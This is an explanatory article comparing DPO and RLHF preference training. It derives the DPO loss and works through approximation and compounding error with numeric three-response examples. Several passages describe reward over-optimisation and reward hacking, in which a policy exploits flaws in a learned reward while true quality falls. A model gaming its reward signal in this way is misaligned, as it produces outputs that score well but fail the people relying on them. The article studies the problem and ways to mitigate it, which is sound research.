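# DPO versus RLHF: does training without a separate reward model avoid approximation error and compounding error?

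## What do RLHF and DPO do, and which errors is DPO said to avoid?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both train a language model on records of human comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a person's choice of the better one. RLHF first uses these records to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model.

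Developers use comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and the method became the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. DPO appeared in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the RLHF pipeline in the open, and that it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. The open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed, and then a lot more research. DPO remains in use, and the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, applied it after supervised fine-tuning.

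Much of DPO's appeal is practical, but it is also said to avoid two sources of error. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a method that trains one inherits its errors, and optimising against that model makes them worse. DPO has no separate reward model, so it should avoid both problems. This argument may be partly right, but it is vague about which errors it means, and DPO and RLHF are more closely related mathematically than it implies.

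### The two stages of RLHF

Before either method begins, the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained language model on examples of good responses to produce the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to responses. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) means the same probability under the reference policy. In the standard recipe, the reference policy generates pairs of responses to many prompts, and people mark the response they prefer in each pair.

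To get from choices to scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

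Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only differences count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

RLHF's first stage fits the reward model. The network usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number. Training minimises

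reward-model loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

over the recorded comparisons, where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. This is logistic regression. The loss is small where the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large where it has the order wrong. If people really do choose as the Bradley-Terry model supposes, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out.

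In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the language model changes. The aim is to

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the responses y drawn from the policy itself. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and beta (β) sets the price of parting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, explain what the penalty is for. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

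A response is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers can't simply differentiate this objective and follow the slope. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of the others, and it clips each update so that the policy cannot change much at once. The critic takes extra memory and computation (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), and the policy must write new responses for every update.

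### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and asks what its exact solution looks like. Put the penalty inside the average, divide by β and flip the sign. The task is now to minimise the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This resembles a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It is not quite one, because the denominator does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by the total repairs that. Call the total Z(x), the sum over every possible response of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and define

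π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals KL(π ‖ π_r) minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled. Researchers knew this formula before DPO. It holds when the policy can be any distribution, but it is of little practical use on its own because nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible texts.

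Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Every reward function is therefore expressible through the policy that is best for it. The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels:

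P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

What remains is to put the language model in training, π, in place of π_r, and to choose its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible:

DPO loss = − average of log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward network's output replaced by β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). This quantity, the implicit reward of a response, is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely.

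Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favors the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate. Each comparison needs four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the frozen reference policy. Training involves no sampling and no critic, and Lambert points out that computing the reference values once in advance can save about half of the peak memory.

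For example, suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the model equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 and −0.069, a gap of 0.139. This fourfold shift in relative probability raises the predicted preference only to 53.5% and lowers the loss to 0.626.

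Now suppose that people prefer the first response 80% of the time. Fitting that needs a reward gap of log 4, or 1.386, and at β = 0.1 the ratio of the two probability ratios must reach 4 to the power 10, about a million. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the policy only has to multiply the probability of each token in the preferred response by about 1.07 and divide that of each token in the rejected response by the same amount. An RLHF reward model that had learned the same 80% preference would also assign a gap of 1.386, and the formula for π_r would then give the same factor of exp(1.386/0.1). Both methods share the objective, and a small β makes its solution lie far from the reference policy.

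According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss have the same best policy if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences perfectly and the reward model minimizes its own loss. Under those conditions, DPO has no error to avoid, so any advantage must come from the ways in which real training departs from them.

### Where the errors enter

Statisticians divide such departures into three kinds. Approximation error remains even with unlimited data, because the model class cannot represent the target. The target is called realizable if the class contains it, and otherwise the class is called misspecified. Estimation error comes from having finitely many comparisons. Optimization error arises when training stops short of the best solution to its objective.

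In RLHF, all three errors can arise in the reward model. The network may be unable to express the reward that people's choices reflect. It is also trained on a limited number of choices, which may not be representative. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a response that people prefer 80% of the time but that wins every comparison in a small sample. With only three comparisons, this happens about half the time. Finally, training may end before the loss reaches its minimum, either by accident or because the developer chooses to stop early.

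The policy stage also adds errors. The language model may be unable to represent π_r for the learned reward, and PPO may fail to find the best policy that the model can represent. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of this difficulty to Z(x). Leaving Z(x) out of PPO's objective does not change the best policy, but it can make the updates very noisy, and the critic meant to reduce that noise is hard to train. The policy stage uses no new human comparisons, so it cannot correct the reward model's errors.

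DPO replaces the two fitting problems with one. Approximation error arises if no setting of the language model's weights yields an implicit reward that matches people's preferences. Estimation error arises from the same limited comparisons as in RLHF, and optimisation error arises from incomplete training on the DPO loss. Both methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, so if people's preferences cannot be represented by a single score per response, both misrepresent those preferences in the same way.

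Approximation error can enter RLHF in two places and DPO in one. This is the intuition behind the claim in DPO's favour, but DPO's single error could still be larger than RLHF's two combined.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, put the three kinds of error into formulas. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, rewards that are linear in d_R features of a response, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a normalising constant. They then bound how much true reward the trained policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. With n comparisons, exact optimisation and a true reward that lies outside the linear class, the bounds are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

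RLHF: β · KL(best policy ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R / n) + ε

DPO: β · KL(best policy ‖ π_ref) + d_P / (βn) + β · KL(best available policy ‖ ideal penalised policy)

The first term comes from the penalty and appears in both bounds. The second is estimation error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The third is approximation error. For RLHF, it is a constant ε, the distance between the true reward and its best linear fit, and no amount of data removes it. For DPO, it is multiplied by β, which the developer controls. If training is also inexact, each bound has another term that shrinks as the number of training steps grows.

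Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can keep its gap shrinking by tuning β, while RLHF cannot. However, their analysis assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, which are very different from neural networks. The divergence in DPO's last term also depends on β, because the ideal penalised policy becomes sharper as the penalty weakens, so the product of β and the divergence need not vanish as β approaches zero.

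### What "compounding error" can mean

People use the phrase for two different processes, and a remedy for one need not touch the other.

Error amplification happens between the stages of RLHF. If the reward model scores every response slightly too high or too low, the errors may cancel when averaged over ordinary responses. But the policy stage moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses, which include those scored too high by mistake. Under the formula for π_r, if the reward model overrates a response by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the best policy for that reward makes the response e³, or about 20, times as likely as it should be relative to a correctly scored one. At β = 1, the same error raises its relative likelihood by only 35%.

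The visible result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising with further training while true quality falls. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain this by Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They compare it to a pupil learning to copy answers because finished homework earns praise.

Token-by-token error can build up within a single response because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the model puts a wrong date in its opening sentence, later sentences may build on it. If every token had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, a 100-token response would have about a 37% chance of containing no serious mistakes, and a 500-token response would have less than a 1% chance. This calculation is only an illustration,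 since real mistakes are not independent and a model can sometimes correct itself.

Only error amplification is directly connected to the reward model. Token-by-token error comes from how language models generate text, which is the same whether they are trained with DPO or PPO. If DPO reduces this error, something else about the training must be the cause.

### Who claims what

Rafailov and colleagues claim less for DPO than its later reputation suggests. They describe it as stable, simple to implement and light on computation, and report that it performs at least as well as PPO in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This is what they mean when they say DPO works "without reinforcement learning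 or loss of generality".

This is a claim that DPO loses nothing compared with RLHF, not that RLHF suffers from an error that DPO avoids. The paper's main text does not mention compounding error either. On over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues only ask how it appears under DPO and whether a slight late decline in their own dialogue results is an example of it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues went further, arguing that RLHF rests on two approximations: that a score for each response can replace pairwise preferences, and that a reward model trained on the collected data will generalise to the different responses that the policy produces. DPO, they write, "bypasses the second approximation" but still relies heavily on scores. This is probably the clearest wording of the claim. Strictly speaking, though, it concerns generalisation to unfamiliar responses, which can fail even when the reward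 model's class contains the true reward function. They also describe the benefit inconsistently, calling the avoidance of reward fitting a "purported advantage" in one section and a "clear advantage" in the next.

*Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses something closer to approximation error in the strict sense. It favors DPO over RLHF "because it removes the possibility that the reward model underfits". A commenter found this plausible for the small models in the 2023 experiments but asked why it should hold for larger ones. The reply was that even the largest reward models may not be good enough, since larger ones had so far done better, and that it would be good not to have to assume they are. The reply also acknowledged that nobody seemed to have tested whether DPO scales better.

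The textbooks' claims are more cautious. Xiao and Zhu warn that "a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome of policy learning" and present DPO as the alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes DPO as easier to implement and less computationally demanding. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, crediting DPO with avoiding both reward-model fitting and "the dependencies of the Bradley-Terry model". The claim about Bradley-Terry is wrong, because the DPO loss comes from substituting the implicit reward into that model, and Rafailov and colleagues explicitly say that DPO relies on a preference model of this kind.

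According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage can magnify a reward model's mistakes, and the result is reward hacking or over-optimisation. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that RLHF maximises only a proxy for what people want, so the reward model's flaws can be exploited. It introduces DPO under a heading about circumventing RLHF's pitfalls. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking among the problems that led researchers to methods without reward modelling.

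*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) is the most explicit about which error DPO is said to avoid. It attributes the better results of DPO and a related method over PPO to the fact that neither consults a reward model during training, "thereby avoiding reward over-optimization problems". It also acknowledges that DPO has a different over-optimisation problem, overfitting to its training comparisons. The claim is thus partly true by definition, because a policy cannot exploit a reward model when none scores its new responses. This does not establish whether the quality of those responses holds up.

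All of these statements concern flaws in a learned reward. None contains the word "compounding" or the claim that DPO stops mistakes from building up along a response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead holds that RLHF suits multi-step reasoning because its token-level training "can pinpoint exactly which step went wrong", and that DPO's simpler optimisation comes "at the cost of generalization". *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) questions the premise of the argument by describing DPO as training a reward model within a "restricted reward class", with the finished policy as a by-product.

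The claim that DPO avoids approximation error is strongest when the reward model's class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the true reward. RLHF then learns the closest reward in that class and optimizes the policy for the wrong reward, however many comparisons people supply. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so its only approximation error comes from the policy class. According to Nika and colleagues, a suitable β reduces even that error.

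The strongest argument that DPO avoids amplifying errors concerns responses that nobody has compared. PPO keeps generating new responses and trains the model towards those that the reward model scores highest, including responses unlike any that people have compared, where the score is untested. The DPO loss contains only responses that people have compared. According to this argument, DPO training therefore doesn't amplify errors, because it never searches for responses that a learned reward overrates.

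A claim about token-by-token error would need a different argument. The DPO loss acts directly on every token of the chosen and rejected responses, whereas PPO has to use an imperfect critic to spread a single final score over many tokens. One could argue that DPO therefore teaches a model more reliably to avoid the early mistake that leads to later ones.

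## Does DPO do without a reward model, or fit one inside the policy?

DPO fits a reward model inside the policy. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and the sample code in their appendix returns a reward for each response along with the loss. Minimising the DPO loss means searching the rewards that the language model can express for the one that best explains people's choices. Whether DPO avoids a reward model's approximation error therefore depends on which rewards a language model can express.

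### Which rewards can a policy express?

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices. They also have the same best policy, because the added amount cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities. According to the paper's Theorem 1, a policy can represent every class of equivalent rewards, since each class contains one that equals β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for some policy π. This holds when β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

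That policy can be found by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r. The result is equivalent to r because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and it equals β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) by the formula from which DPO starts. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one reward of this form.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 10. Then β log Z is 2.033, and subtracting it from each reward gives −0.033, 0.967 and −1.033. A policy with probabilities of 33.2%, 36.7% and 30.1% has these implicit rewards. The gaps between responses are unchanged, so the implicit rewards predict the same preferences as the original ones.

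Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that a particular network can produce it. When Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for π_r, they assume a "general non-parametric policy class", which means that the policy can be any probability distribution. Two adjustable numbers are enough to represent any distribution over three responses. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and a network with a few billion weights can't set all their probabilities independently.

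An explicit reward model also has a limited number of weights, so it can't assign arbitrary scores to 10^470 responses. The limited number of weights implies only that there are some rewards each network can't represent. People's preferences presumably have a lot of structure, so either kind of network might capture them well.

### When do RLHF and DPO give the same policy?

A reward model can lose some of the information in the human comparisons but can't add any, and sampling new responses from the policy doesn't produce new human judgments. Information theory therefore seems at first to favour DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and work out when training through a reward model does no worse.

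Swamy and colleagues' main condition is that the reward network and the language model can express the same set of rewards. If they can, and every stage of training reaches its exact optimum, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons give the same policy. The first proof covers a simplified case without a reference policy, where the implicit reward is just the log-probability of the response and a bonus for randomness replaces the KL penalty. A second theorem includes the reference policy, with β set to 1, and shows that RLHF gives the same policy as DPO. This theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can express the policies that would minimise the training losses if any distribution were allowed.

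Both theorems hold because RLHF's first stage and DPO run the same logistic regression over the same set of rewards, so they arrive at the same reward r. By assumption, r is the implicit reward of some policy π that the language model can express. RLHF's second stage looks for the best policy for r. Multiplying π_ref by exp(r/β) gives that policy, and because r is the implicit reward of π, the result is π. If the reinforcement learning stage works perfectly, it ends at the policy that DPO had already found.

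This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover. The simplified theorem doesn't require the shared set of rewards to contain the true one. If the true reward is missing, both methods fit the same wrong reward and produce the same policy, so DPO avoids none of RLHF's error.

Dropping the separate reward model moves the approximation error into the language model rather than removing it. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends on how well suited the language model is to representing people's preferences, compared with the reward model it replaces.

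An explicit reward model and a DPO policy may not be able to represent the same set of rewards in practice. Assuming they can is a reasonable starting point, because the reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model, but a shared architecture doesn't prove it. An explicit reward model scores a finished response as a whole, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens that depends on the same probabilities the model uses to generate text.

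To choose the first word well, a language model must account for how good all the possible continuations are. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function values a choice by everything that may follow it, and Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit reward is closer to a Q-function than to an ordinary reward. Getting from a policy to its Q-function takes only a logarithm, whereas getting from a reward to its best policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every cell.

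Two models may be able to express the same rewards but differ in how easily they learn them from limited data. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, two-stage training usually beat DPO even though the networks were closely matched, which suggests that some assumption behind the idealised theorems fails in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a separate concern about reference policies that strongly favour the worse response, but this is a problem with the starting point, not an approximation error.

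### What if the policy cannot express the true reward?

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the case that Theorem 1 leaves out, a policy with a limited number of weights. They otherwise assume ideal conditions for DPO: people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model supposes, the choice frequencies equal the true probabilities, and training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

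Under these conditions, they prove that DPO picks the expressible reward r that minimises

sum over pairs of n(pair) · d( P_true(pair), P_r(pair) )

Here n(pair) measures how often people compared the two responses, P_true is the true chance that they prefer the first, and P_r is the chance r predicts. d is the KL divergence between the two chances. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection, in which DPO replaces the true reward with the nearest one the policy can express, and the comparison counts determine what "nearest" means.

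If the policy can express the true reward, every term in the sum can be zero, so the counts make no difference. Otherwise some predictions have to be wrong, and DPO keeps errors small on pairs that people compared often by allowing large errors on pairs they rarely compared.

An explicit reward model makes the same kind of compromise if it can't express the true reward, because it minimises the same sum over its own set of rewards. But RLHF deals with the policy's limits separately. Its reward model can score a response correctly even if the policy can't act on that score precisely. The second stage then looks for the best policy available, weighting responses by how likely the policy is to produce them. Once the reward model has learned the right scores, it no longer matters how often people compared two responses. In DPO, the comparison counts also affect which compromise a limited policy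 makes, and they are poorly suited to selecting the best one.

### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are again 2, 3 and 1. Response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. This time the policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2.00.

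The difference in implicit reward is βθ between responses 1 and 3 and −βθ between responses 2 and 3, so no value of θ gives both response 1 and response 2 a higher implicit reward than response 3. The true reward is higher for both, with gaps of 1 and 2, so this policy cannot represent it.

Now suppose that nearly all the data compare responses 1 and 3. People prefer response 1 in 73% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. DPO matches this gap by setting βθ = 1, so with β = 10 it moves θ to +0.1. The probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the expected reward falls to 1.97. Response 2, the best of the three, is now the least likely. Under the new implicit reward, people would choose response 2 over response 3 only 27% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. The data contain hardly any comparisons of these two responses that could correct the error.

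Optimising the true reward moves θ the other way. For small θ, the expected reward is about 2 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3. The penalised objective is therefore about

2 − θ/3 − βθ²/3

which is highest at θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05 when β is 10. The probability of response 2 rises to 35.0% and the expected reward to 2.02.

The table gives results for other data mixtures, all with β = 10. The counts are for pairs 1–3, 1–2 and 2–3, in that order.

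| Training | θ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost only pair 1–3 | +0.10 | 1.97 |
| DPO, counts 50, 5, 5 | +0.04 | 1.99 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.04 | 2.01 |
| Optimising the true reward | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| Optimising the true reward, any distribution allowed | – | 2.07 |

The last two rows show that RLHF also has an approximation error here. Even with a perfect reward model, a policy with one adjustable number reaches only 2.02 out of a possible 2.07. DPO has the same limit and falls further short when the data is skewed.

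With equal counts, DPO moves in the right direction and gets most of the available gain. If pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are equally common, θ moves the wrong way only when pair 1–3 is more than about 65% of the data. But balancing the data doesn't always help. If β is 1 and the reference policy has θ = 2, where it already gives response 1 about 87% of the time, DPO with equal counts lowers the expected reward from 1.90 to 1.87. Training takes probability away from response 1, and most of it goes to the worst response because the reference policy gives response 2 very little probability.

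Optimising the true reward exactly can't lower the expected reward in this way. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy that scores higher on the penalised objective must have at least as high an expected reward. But this guarantee requires a correct reward model. If RLHF's reward model could express only the rewards that this policy can represent, it would learn the same wrong scores from the skewed data, and the second stage would also move θ to +0.1, as the argument of Swamy and colleagues implies. RLHF does better in this example only because its reward model can express rewards that the policy can't.

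The skewed counts would not arise if developers drew pairs from this reference policy, as in the standard recipe. Each pair of different responses would then be equally common, and DPO would improve the policy. However, many developers reuse public datasets containing responses from other models. In these datasets, a response is typically compared with just one other, and most possible pairs never appear. The counts are then far from balanced, but this alone doesn't show whether they make a large model worse.

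DPO fails in this example because the policy can't express the true reward and the mixture of comparisons is unlucky. The example rules out insufficient data, failed optimisation and poor coverage as causes, the last because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

### Can extra variables repair DPO?

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. The loss adds this number to the response's implicit reward, so training can fit people's choices partly through the policy and partly through the extra numbers. Only the policy remains after training.

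Without a restriction, the extra numbers could explain all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only patterns that would give the reference policy no reason to change if they were themselves the reward. More exactly, if δ(y) is the extra number for response y, the average of

δ(y) · (gradient of log π_ref(y|x) with respect to the weights)

over the reference policy's responses must be zero. This average is the direction in which reinforcement learning would first push the policy if δ were the reward. The extra numbers can thus absorb only the part of the true reward that the policy can't act on, at least while it stays near its starting point.

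In the three-response example, the rule gives responses 1 and 2 the same extra number, while response 3 can have a different one. Giving the first two 1.5 more than the third accounts for people's preference for both over response 3. The policy then only has to fit the remaining gap between responses 1 and 2, which requires 2βθ = −1. At β = 10, this gives θ = −0.05, which no longer depends on the counts and matches the result of optimising the true reward by the approximate formula.

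AuxDPO in effect brings back part of a separate reward model. Its extra numbers are rewards that don't depend on the policy's probabilities, although they exist only for the training responses and can't score new ones. AuxDPO is meant to correct DPO's approximation error by loosening the tie between reward and policy that defines DPO.

For large models, AuxDPO only approximates the rule. It estimates the average from the training responses in each batch and adds a penalty when that average is not zero. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

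Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions. In one setting they trained on part of the benchmark used for testing, and in the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They measured how often a model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, beat AuxDPO in one of them.

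The largest differences came from training on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, DPO made the smallest model 8% less accurate than before training, while AuxDPO made it 18% more accurate. When the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote out its answers to MMLU-Pro, it got 25.4% right before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when the researchers trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, with the model getting 46.6% right after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

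These gains are sizeable, but they are only indirect evidence that misspecification causes DPO's errors, because the extra variables might help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels. Gopalan and colleagues also report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the theory, because freezing the other parts of the networks limits the rewards that the policy can express. None of the tests included PPO, so they don't show whether RLHF would have done better than DPO on the same data, or whether AuxDPO comes close to RLHF in a real language model.

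The mathematics behind AuxDPO also applies only in a narrow range. It approximates the implicit reward as a linear function of the weights and the RLHF objective as a quadratic function, as in the calculation of θ = −0.05 above. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error becomes arbitrarily small if β is large enough, because a heavy penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. They don't say how large β must be for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so ordinary DPO training may well lie outside the range where the approximation is good.

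The three-response example shows how much this can matter. Gopalan and colleagues ran it with settings that correspond to β = 1. AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 2.20 with both skewed and balanced data, while DPO's expected reward was 1.90 with skewed data and 2.17 with balanced data. But the exact solution to the penalised objective at β = 1 is close to θ = −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moved θ only about half as far as it should have.

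DPO's failure in the example doesn't depend on a large β, because the gaps in implicit reward are exactly proportional to θ. At β = 0.1, DPO gets an expected reward of 1.98 if the comparison counts are 50, 5 and 5, and 2.97 if they are equal. With a weak penalty, the policy puts almost all its probability on one response, and the mixture of comparisons determines which one.

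## When does leaving out the separate reward model reduce error?

Leaving out the reward model reduces error if the language model can represent people's preferences and the reward model cannot. If the language model is the weaker of the two, DPO does worse than RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves both results and also analyzes the cases where both models are adequate or both are too weak.

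To isolate approximation error, they give both methods unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy. They also assume perfect optimisation and people who choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model supposes. They score a policy by

average true reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the objective that RLHF and DPO share, with the true reward in place of a learned one. Here a realizable policy is one whose class contains the policy with the highest possible score.

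| | Reward model realizable | Reward model misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy realizable | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF may fall short |
| Policy misspecified | RLHF reaches the best policy in its class; DPO may fall short | Either may do better; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

When both models are realizable, DPO and RLHF perform equally well, even in the case that worries Yang and colleagues, where the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. The DPO loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap between the two responses equals the true reward gap. The policy with that gap is also the best policy for RLHF, even if it still favours the worse response.

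### When only the reward model is too weak

Shi and colleagues illustrate this case with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A and B each have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The reward model's only limitation is that it must score C exactly halfway between A and B.

People split evenly between A and B, so these two should have the same score, but then C gets that score as well. Raising A above C would push B below C by the same amount. With all three pairs equally common, the best fit gives every response the same score. RLHF's second stage then leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy still produces the bad response a third of the time and scores 0.67. More comparisons would not raise that figure.

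A DPO policy without this limitation can match people's choices exactly. At β = 0.1, it cuts the probability of C to about 0.002% and reaches the highest possible score, 0.96. This is the clearest case in which DPO avoids a reward model's approximation error.

Leaving out the separate reward model reduces error only when the language model can express something the reward model can't, which is most plausible when the reward model is much smaller. Shi and colleagues mention OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a language model with 175 billion.

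### When only the policy is too weak

Now suppose the reward model can express any reward, but the policy has to keep the log-probability of C halfway between those of A and B. RLHF learns the correct rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Its policy can't make both A and B more likely than C, so it does best by putting almost all the probability on one of them. At β = 0.1, the average reward is nearly 1, and the score after the penalty is 0.89.

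DPO fails because of the same tie as the weak reward model. It can't favour A over C without also favouring C over B, and the comparisons push equally in both directions. The policy therefore doesn't change and scores 0.67, however much people dislike C and however small β is.

Fresh samples don't necessarily solve this problem. Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs that are labeled according to the true preferences. In a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, they prove that online DPO also stays at the reference policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates closer to RLHF's objective. With β = 1 and a cap on how far the policy can move, online DPO scores 8.0 and RLHF scores 9.9.

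Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a "degenerate and symmetric reward function", because DPO leaves the policy unchanged only while A and B are exactly tied. But their own three-response example has no such tie, and it supports the same conclusion more strongly because DPO can make the policy worse than the reference policy.

### When both are too weak

If the reward model and the policy have the same limitation, the two methods fit the same wrong reward and perform equally well, as Swamy and colleagues' argument implies. In the example with A, B and C, both score 0.67.

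If the reward model and the policy have different limitations, either method can do better, regardless of which model is more expressive. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can express only one reward function, which scores A slightly above C and B slightly below C. This reward is wrong about B and fits the comparisons less well than equal scores would. RLHF still scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO, because the reward happens to move probability from C to A.

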